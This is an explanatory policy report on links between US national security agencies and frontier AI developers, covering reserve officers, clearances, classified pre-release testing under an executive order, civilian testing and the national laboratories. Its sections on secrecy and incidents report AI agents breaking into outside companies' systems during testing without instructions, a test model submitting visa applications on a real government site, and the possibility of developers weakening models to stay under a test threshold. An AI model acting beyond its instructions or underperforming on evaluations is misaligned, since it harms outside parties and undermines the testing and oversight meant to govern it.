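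The NSA could still lose its early access. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, including the newer Mythos 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the restrictions cut off some of the agency's users. Those users presumably depended on a service that Anthropic controlled, because a copy on the NSA's own network would have been much harder to take away.

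The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, plans to create a new organisation for AI as part of the agency's biggest restructuring in at least a decade, according to unnamed current and former officials cited in Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). The new organisation's head would have the effective authority of a deputy director, and Rudd has told senior staff that he may recruit someone from outside the agency.

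## Reserve officers and cleared staff

People also move between frontier developers and national security agencies. Technology executives serve part-time as army officers, researchers get security clearances, and former officials take jobs at developers. Each of these steps requires the person's consent, but not always their employer's.

### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army set up Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, a reserve unit for senior technology executives. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers on "targeted projects". The first four members joined directly as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually take more than 15 years to reach. The Army added three more in June 2026.

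| Officer | Position when commissioned | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | 2025 |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | 2025 |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up; formerly OpenAI's chief research officer | 2025 |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | 2026 |
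| Sam Pullara | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | 2026 |
| Serkan Piantino | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research; formerly a vice president at Reddit | 2026 |

The Wall Street Journal reported at the launch that the officers would serve about 120 hours a year and could do much of the work remotely. The Army's chief spokesman, Colonel Dave Butler, told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with "broader conceptual things", such as how to recruit and train technical people. A month later they were still in training and had no assignments, according to Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (2025).

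By June 2026 their work had come much closer to what their companies sell. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits them with influencing data analysis for munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's arsenals and depots, and early strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. The Army does not describe their advice or what it changed as a result, so it is hard to tell how much the unit has achieved.

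The Army could have got this advice from consultants, as the journalist Peter Suciu pointed out in a National Interest article summarised in Al Bayan's *من وادي السيليكون إلى البنتاغون*. He suggested that it may want the authority and accountability that come with rank, since officers can command subordinates and are subject to military law. Neither seems to matter much for someone who gives advice for three weeks a year. A commission also lets the Army call the officer up in a war or national emergency, and federal law protects reservists' civilian jobs, so Meta could not stop Bosworth from going. But the Army would still have no right to the model weights, which belong to Meta.

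The unit has fairly weak ties to frontier developers. In June 2026 the Army listed Weil as OpenAI's former product chief, which left Bosworth as the only member it listed as a current executive at a large developer. Junior recruits may bring in more practical knowledge. The Army is now offering direct commissions as lieutenants and captains to people with a few years' experience in technology, most of whom will join operational units, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. The Army has also cut the time needed to bring them in from over 18 months to about six. The Navy Reserve started its own search for commercial technologists in June 2026 (Jamison 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*).

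### The conflict-of-interest objection

Critics object that these officers advise the Army while their employers sell to it. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. An officer could steer the Army towards products like his company's, or learn what the Army plans to buy before competitors do.

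The Army replied, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, that the officers would not work on projects involving their employers. They could not share information with those employers or take part in projects that might bring the officers or their companies financial gain. The federal conflict-of-interest statute, which generally applies to reserve officers on duty, makes it a crime for government personnel to take part in a "particular matter", such as a contract, in which they or their employer have a financial interest. An officer can comply by recusing himself, without selling his shares.

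Recusal works well for contracts but much less well for strategy, which seems to be most of what the unit does. If Palantir bids for a contract, Sankar can stay out of the decision. But a broad strategy often isn't a "particular matter" under the statute, even though it can be worth more to a company than any single contract. OpenAI was already working with Anduril on defence against drones when Weil received his commission, and Palantir sells the Army data-analysis software. The Army hasn't said which officers worked on which subjects, so Weil may not have worked on the drone strategy, nor Sankar on the munitions data.

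The Army's promise is wider than the statute, because it covers any project that could bring financial gain. Applied strictly, it would keep Sankar away from almost everything the Army does with data. So either the officers can do very little or the Army interprets its promise loosely. The Army could answer much of the objection by publishing a list of the officers' projects and recusals.

It is even harder to stop information from reaching the companies. An executive who learns that the Army wants thousands of cheap drones may tell no one, but he will still know it when he sets his company's research budget. Ordinary procurement rules let officials exclude a bidder that has had unfair access to inside information. Those rules don't cover other transaction agreements, so officials would have to write similar protection into each one.

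### How a clearance works

Nobody can apply for a security clearance on their own initiative. A government agency, or a cleared company working for one, has to sponsor the person for a job that requires access to secrets. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether the person is trustworthy enough. Only American citizens can normally get a clearance, which rules out many researchers at frontier developers. (Export controls can separately bar foreign staff from certain models.)

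A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. Executive Order 13526 also requires a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that the person's work requires the particular information. For example, a researcher cleared to fix a translation model may not read classified files about submarines unless the work requires them.

A company also needs a sponsor, either an agency or a cleared contractor, to put it forward for a facility clearance because the company needs access to classified information for particular work. The company's top manager and security officer must get personal clearances, and the chair of its board normally must too. The company can formally exclude other directors from classified information. It can also put the classified work in a subsidiary and exclude the parent company, which is easier for developers that already have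 a separate government business, as OpenAI and Google do.

The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to disclose significant foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. This matters for frontier developers because they have raised so much money abroad, with OpenAI's investors including SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no board seat, the government may require little more than a board resolution that denies the investor access to secrets. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government can insist that cleared Americans run the classified business with almost no interference from the owner. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, long enough for a developer to release several generations of models.

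Cleared staff must keep classified information secret for life unless the government declassifies it, even after they change jobs, they lose their clearance or their company's contract ends. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to prepublication review, in which they show relevant writing to the government before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Companies also need permission to publish information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified. These rules are a real drawback for machine learning researchers, because they build their reputations on papers and a few months' delay can let another team publish first.

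### A fault that a researcher can't explain

Suppose a cleared researcher supports a copy of her company's model on an intelligence agency's network. She finds that when the model translates long messages in one dialect, it sometimes drops the word "not", so "the shipment will not leave on Friday" becomes "the shipment will leave on Friday". The commercial version has the same weights, so it almost certainly has the same fault. The agency has classified the messages, the fact that it intercepts that dialect, and the error rate of its translations.

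She can't show her uncleared colleagues the sentence, name the dialect or tell them how often the error occurs. Even suggesting that they "test the northern dialects" might reveal whom the agency is listening to. Her manager can't order her to explain, and disclosing secrets about intercepted communications is a crime.

She can ask the agency to approve an unclassified warning, perhaps that the model mishandles negation in long translations. Her colleagues could then test dozens of languages and might well find the fault, but she couldn't confirm that it was the right one. If a commercial customer reports the same error, the company can discuss and fix it freely as long as she doesn't mention the connection. Without such a report, an uncleared chief executive may have to decide whether to delay a release over a problem that an employee can't describe.

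A clearance binds only the researcher who holds it, so her company's model stays unclassified unless she puts secrets from classified messages into its training data.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

In June 2026 NSPM-11 also ordered the creation of a more general pool of outside experts. The White House gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, until 3 October to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "non-governmental AI talent". OPM had to start work by that date but didn't have to have the reserve ready. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* describes the reserve as private-sector help "on an as-needed basis". NSPM-11 doesn't specify the reserve's size, its pay or who could call it up.

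Two months after the deadline, it was still being planned. On 1 December OPM briefly published a draft recruitment site, scout.gov, and then took it down. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarises a Washington Sun report based on screenshots, says that volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and "where they fail". An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft by mistake but that it reflected the president's order. Because the site was a draft, the terms could still change.

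According to the draft, volunteers must be American citizens with security clearances. If they need a clearance before they apply, the reserve will mostly attract people who already do government work, whom the government presumably knows how to reach. The government would gain more by sponsoring clearances for researchers who have never worked with it.

The volunteers would probably be "special government employees", a status for people who work for the government for up to 130 days a year, and they would not advise on matters tied to their employers. That rule is sensible, but if an OpenAI model failed on a military network, the volunteers from OpenAI, who would understand it best, would have to stay out. Researchers at Anthropic or Google could help, but their companies might profit from a rival's embarrassment. The conflict-of-interest statute allows waivers, and OPM could decide in advance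 when to grant them. According to the draft, the rules were still being worked out with ethics officials. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told the Washington Sun that such an arrangement "has been tried, and it has been difficult".

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists made a more basic criticism, calling outside advisers a "band aid" for a government that needs skilled staff of its own. Over a thousand people have left the government's main cybersecurity agency. OPM has a separate programme for full-time staff, the Tech Force. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that it had placed roughly 500 engineers in agencies by mid-November. Those engineers are probably more useful than reservists for everyday work, because they are there before anything goes wrong. The reserve would be useful for rarer problems that only someone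 who trains frontier models is likely to understand.

### Officials who join developers

Senior officials have also moved to the developers:

- OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the NSA and Cyber Command.
- Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, to lead its national security policy.
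- Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president and vice chairman in January 2026.
- OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had been Secretary of the Army until September 2026, as "senior counsellor for national security modernisation" that November.

A director like Nakasone has more formal power over a developer than any reserve officer, because the board can accept or reject a defence strategy. He is supposed to use that power in OpenAI's interest, not the NSA's. OpenAI dropped its military ban five months before Nakasone joined, so the dates don't support the idea that such people brought it into defence work. Former officials probably have more effect on how well a company sells to the government than on whether it decides to.

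Driscoll swore in Detachment 201's second group five months before OpenAI announced his new job. He will help OpenAI's teams understand what national security organisations need and deal with government officials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Federal law normally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, and permanently bars them from representing a company to the government on specific contracts they worked on. Driscoll can still tell OpenAI's engineers how the Army works and what its soldiers complain about, as long as he reveals no secrets.

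## Classified government testing before release

Reservists and cleared engineers mostly help the government with models that customers can already use. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets officials test a model before its developer releases it. The order was a response to Anthropic's Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. In April, the preview version of Mythos found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

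The administration had considered going further. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and under a later one the government would have asked for 90 days of access instead of 30. In May Trump pulled a draft hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal.

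### How the order works

The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's cyber capabilities. The order doesn't describe the tests, but one might give the model a copy of the software that runs a power station and check whether it can find an unknown flaw and write a program to exploit it.

The Director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The White House text is slightly unclear about whether the director also decides whether each model meets that threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that the director does, which seems right.

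A model's designation matters only if its developer joins a voluntary framework. The developer can then ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If the model will be covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure fix their systems before attackers get similar tools.

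The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to forty banks and power companies on 1 April, officials could have it from 2 March. The public might not get it until May or June, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

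The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It gives them no power to stop the release, and its clause against mandatory licences also covers preclearance and permits.

The order gives developers little legal protection in return. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days or leaked details of its design, the developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

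### What becomes secret

The benchmarking process is classified, which would include the test tasks and scoring. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning which tests led to that decision. The government produces this information itself, so the information meets the ownership test for classification.

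The model's weights, training data and training methods remain the company's private property, as with a licensed copy. But a developer could run into trouble if it trained a later model on secret test tasks that officials had shown to its cleared staff.

Taking part may still mean revealing a lot to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break it. Federal systems would then hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would make those systems attractive to hackers.

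### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Observers had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House chose to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official explained that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

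The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) adds Google, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, lists these six companies as participants. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. The White House does not appear to have published its own list. None of these accounts mentions xAI, but they may be incomplete.

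Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. They said that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which is a serious gap because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

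The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which summarises Axios' reporting, adds that developers' own employees have only limited use of a model during the review. If so, taking part would be a burden, since researchers would be without full use of their newest model for up to a month. But The Blaze also describes the framework as classified, which contradicts Axios, so this detail may be wrong too.

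The secrecy probably hurts smaller companies most, because a start-up that hasn't seen the rules can't tell whether to plan for a month's delay to its launch. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, and neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have named a covered model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework has delayed or changed any release.

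### Whether it amounts to licensing

The government's best-documented reviews took place before the framework was finished, and critics cite them when they argue that the system is licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case. Export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June, ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, having told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the full launch followed the next day.

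The think tank argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, though OpenAI may also have wanted to give its partners time to fix their systems, or to stay on good terms with a large customer.

The order's text supports the opposite view. Another article in Just Security argues that the administration could not have created a mandatory licence without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. This is probably right about a licence based on the order alone, but the June restriction relied on export law, a separate power that the order leaves intact. A developer can legally refuse the review, but officials might then use that power against its model.

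"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, which needed the government's approval for a full launch and waited 13 days for it. Whether the phrase fits the framework since August is much less certain, because no public case shows a developer refusing a review or officials holding up a release under it.

A licensing law would normally give developers a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. A developer that agrees to an informal request gets none of these, so in this respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a licence would be. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A company that wasn't chosen would find it very hard to prove that such a conflict was the reason,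 because the criteria are secret or don't exist.

Others think the order is too weak. An article in Just Security on the history of the May draft notes that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". According to the article, the benchmark is a good foundation for a mandatory review, but the administration was unwilling to create one. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary system will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out or the review is too short.

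### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Its other leaders include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to advise the president.

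The NSA still controls the benchmark, while the force has concentrated on what happens after a model causes an incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real government website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and assigned Michael to design a reporting process. The day after that assignment, the NSA, CISA and NIST published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

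The task force cannot yet compel companies and for now relies on a voluntary accord that six of them signed with Trump in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Clayton is only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and his review is meant to work within existing law.

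At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Private auditors could check some of what outsiders can't see, but an auditor without a clearance could not read the NSA's test results, even for a model it was auditing.

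### Civilian testing at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department was already testing unreleased models before the order. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI assesses biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

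The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this voluntary testing is enough. Under its proposal, developers could give CAISI any model with significantly new abilities a few weeks before release, without a new law. The proposal is simple, but CAISI has no permanent legal standing and is vulnerable to political pressure. Its previous director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

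Civilian testing isn't necessarily public either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. But CAISI and the developer can agree to publish an unclassified result, and the company's engineers can discuss it without security clearances. Only an authorised official can release a classified NSA result, and an engineer who reveals it may be committing a crime.

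### Secrecy and safety

The best reason to classify a test of hacking ability is that its contents may help hackers. If a model finds a way into software that hospitals use, publishing the test would expose every hospital that hadn't fixed the flaw. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, and the scores would then mean little. A developer that knew the threshold could weaken a model just enough to stay below it.

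Classification also lets testers use what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. They can check whether a model can reproduce a method that another country uses but no public researcher has described. Classified facilities may protect an unreleased model better than a commercial office, although the Congressional Research Service's warning about collecting so much in one place applies here too.

The main objection is that outsiders can't check the results. If the NSA's tests miss a dangerous skill, such as tricking employees into giving up passwords, outsiders can't point it out. If the tests overstate a model's abilities, its developer can't publish the details to show why the result is wrong. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, interpretable benchmarks. Taylor set up the Commerce Department's testing center and now runs an AI company.

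The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Their checks would catch some technical errors without making the tests public, but the centers depend on the Pentagon for funding, so they might hesitate to embarrass the NSA. The federation's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, poses no obvious security risk.

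Secrecy is therefore easy to defend for the test tasks and fairly easy for the threshold. It is much harder to defend for the framework, which explains how companies and the government deal with each other and is not classified by the order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

More secrecy could keep incidents like those of summer 2026 from the public. From July to September, disclosures revealed that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside companies' systems during testing. The public learned of such incidents from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

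If the NSA had been reviewing the same models at the time, the developers could still have disclosed everything about their own tests, because the review would have made only the government's tests and results secret. However, the unpublished framework may contain wider nondisclosure terms. The developers also could not have disclosed everything if the agents had escaped from a classified test or training project.

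| Disclosure | Possible if the test had been classified? |
|---|---|
| A breached company reports an intrusion | Yes, from its own records, though it might not know whose agent was responsible |
| The developer admits that its agent did it | Only if officials agreed to reveal the connection |
| The developer explains the agent's task and how it escaped | Mostly not, unless officials declassified the details |
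| Independent researchers study the logs | Only with clearances, and officials would review what they published |
| The developer informs a foreign regulator | Only with the US government's permission |

The public would still have heard about some of the break-ins, but might not have learned that AI agents had carried them out without instructions. That was the most important fact for other developers, who needed to check whether their own test systems had the same weakness. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, but an official could have a legitimate reason to protect a secret task, and the explanation of the escape would then be secret too.

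Better security might have prevented some of the incidents, since an agent on a network with no internet connection can't easily break into another company. This is a reason to isolate test networks, which a developer can do without classifying anything.

The order's benchmark might not have given a warning either. It measures whether a model can attack a computer system, but the incidents also depended on whether the model would do so without being asked. A model might score below the threshold and still act outside its instructions. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, public or classified, should be only a first screen, alongside incident reporting and further tests when later training changes a model.

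Officials could avoid much of the harm secrecy can cause by deciding before a classified test begins what the developer may say if something goes wrong. For example, they could agree that the developer may always name the model, tell the victim how the agent got in and describe the fix, while the task stays secret. Michael could include such a rule in the reporting process he is designing.

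## National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The NSA tests frontier models for hacking ability. The Department of Energy can use them for much more, because its 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, decades of scientific data and the scientists who design America's nuclear weapons. Most of the laboratories concentrate on open science, such as particle physics and energy research. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia also design nuclear weapons and check that existing ones still work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department.

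The weapons laboratories keep open and classified work on separate networks. A Los Alamos physicist might share a simulation of a battery material with a university over the open network, then go to a secure room to study how a warhead's plutonium has aged. The same commercial AI model could help with both, so a developer that starts with civilian science at a laboratory is already close to weapons work.

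### Five ways in

A company can work with a national laboratory under five main kinds of agreement, which differ mostly in who pays and who owns the results. A memorandum of understanding records what the two sides hope to do together. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) covers a project that laboratory and company staff work on together, such as a method for getting language models to write reliable simulation code. In a strategic partnership project, which the Department of Energy used to call "work for others", a company pays the laboratory to do research for it. A user-facility agreement lets outside researchers use a laboratory machine, such as a supercomputer or an X-ray source. Under a lease, a company can build on federal land.

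| Agreement | Who pays | Who normally owns results and data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side covers its own costs | Left to a later agreement |
| CRADA | Both contribute, but the laboratory cannot pay the company | Each side owns what its staff invent; the company can negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions, and the government keeps a licence to use them; new data can stay private for up to five years |
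| Strategic partnership project | The company, at full cost | The company can usually own inventions and keep the data private |
| User-facility agreement, open research | The government | Users own their inventions, subject to a government licence, and are expected to publish |
| User-facility agreement, private research | The user, at full cost | The user |
| Land lease | The company, which pays for the land and the building | The company |

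A developer that wants to avoid having its research classified is safest paying a national laboratory's full price, because the government then has the weakest claim to the results. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the government gets a licence to the inventions. A licence is less than ownership, but an official could cite it under the ownership test in Executive Order 13526.

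### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI's work at Los Alamos is the best-documented case of a frontier model entering a weapons laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model in the same series, and researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. Los Alamos announced at the same time that Venado would move to a classified network.

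Venado opened in April 2024 and was used for open science in its first year, but Los Alamos National Laboratory had always planned to move it to the secure network, according to the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). OpenAI therefore knew from the start that its model would run on that network. The move took place in 2025, and by 28 August the machine was running OpenAI's o3.

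The two sides do not appear to have published their contract, so most of its terms, including the price, are unknown. OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for this work and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. It did not claim a right to veto a use. In its later Pentagon agreement, OpenAI kept its models in the cloud and ran its own safeguards. At Los Alamos the model runs on the laboratory's machine, so OpenAI probably depends on the laboratory and on OpenAI's cleared staff to learn how scientists are using the model.

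Public descriptions of the uses are also fairly vague. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among Venado's future tasks. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its scientists have to use experiments and simulations to predict whether old plutonium will still behave as designed. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that the machine was already assisting this research. But Venado also runs ordinary physics simulations, and neither account describes any contribution by o3 itself. The laboratory also stated that scientists use OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications", but that figure covers all the national laboratories, and much of the use may have nothing to do with weapons.

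OpenAI supplied the laboratory with a copy of a finished model, o3. This is the shallowest of the five depths described in the first section. Because the laboratory received only a copy, o3 did not become secret, and anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could use it that summer. If the laboratory trained its copy further on weapons data, it would have good reason to treat that copy's weights as classified, but neither side has announced any such training.

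The laboratory probably won't return its copy of OpenAI's model. Equipment that has held classified data cannot return to ordinary use until officials are satisfied that nothing secret remains on it, and the laboratory would gain little from that process because OpenAI already has the model. OpenAI could effectively end the arrangement by not supplying newer models, which would leave the weapons laboratories with one that falls further behind every few months.

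### What the Genesis order requires

In November 2025 President Trump made such partnerships a national programme through an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and was secret from the beginning, but most of the Genesis Mission's announced work is open science.

The order requires the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud services with federal datasets, scientific AI models and automated laboratories. For example, an AI agent could propose a new alloy, test it in a simulation, and send a robot instructions for making a sample.

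The order requires the platform to meet "applicable" standards for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must follow export controls and uniform rules on data access. The department must apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to anyone seeking access, and must set clear policies on who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments.

The word "applicable" in these requirements means that existing law still determines what is secret, so an unclassified protein dataset does not become classified when the department adds it to the platform. Vetting is different from a security clearance, so a foreign graduate student might pass the department's checks for open research. The order leaves the department to set those checks.

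The Genesis Mission platform will have separate open, restricted and classified environments, and will host "frontier-scale" models for scientists across the laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. The department also plans to open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies", according to its *Genesis Mission* site. A company could therefore use the platform for years without handling classified material.

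### Memoranda and funded work

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, but not Meta. Every signatory either had answered a request for information or already had a related project with the department, according to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

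The memoranda committed the companies to very little. A memorandum of this kind normally creates no duty to spend money or deliver a model, and *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes Oracle's as non-binding. However, the texts varied. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reported that Radical AI, a materials start-up with no active department project, negotiated its own version. OpenAI's Venado agreement, signed almost a year earlier, is much stronger evidence of its involvement in weapons work than its signature on a Genesis memorandum.

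In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring possible partners together. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, runs it through an intermediary called TechWerx. The consortium organises working groups on subjects such as data standards and model validation, helps members respond to funding opportunities, and executes agreements, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). Joining it does not give a company a research contract or access to secrets.

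That July the Department of Energy (2026) announced that consortium members had committed more than $800 million in support to the mission, including computing, cloud credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. The department did not break down the total or explain how it had valued the contributions, which matters because giving scientists access to a model costs its developer much less than the list price.

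By November, industry had committed $2.5 billion and the consortium had around 70 members, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion more. Even so, Darío Gil, the mission's director, said "we are limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

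| Item | Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with 24 organisations, December 2025 | None stated | Intentions to cooperate |
| Partner commitments | Over $800 million in July 2026; $2.5 billion by November | Computing, model access and other support promised to the mission |
| Twelve Phase II awards, October 2026 | $159 million | Department funding for research teams |
| NNSA pilot with Amazon Web Services, January 2026 | $10 million | A contract for classified work |

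The funded projects are mostly scientific. The Department of Energy chose the first 278 in July 2026. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026) reports that universities led 168 of them, department laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. A further round in October brought the first year's total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

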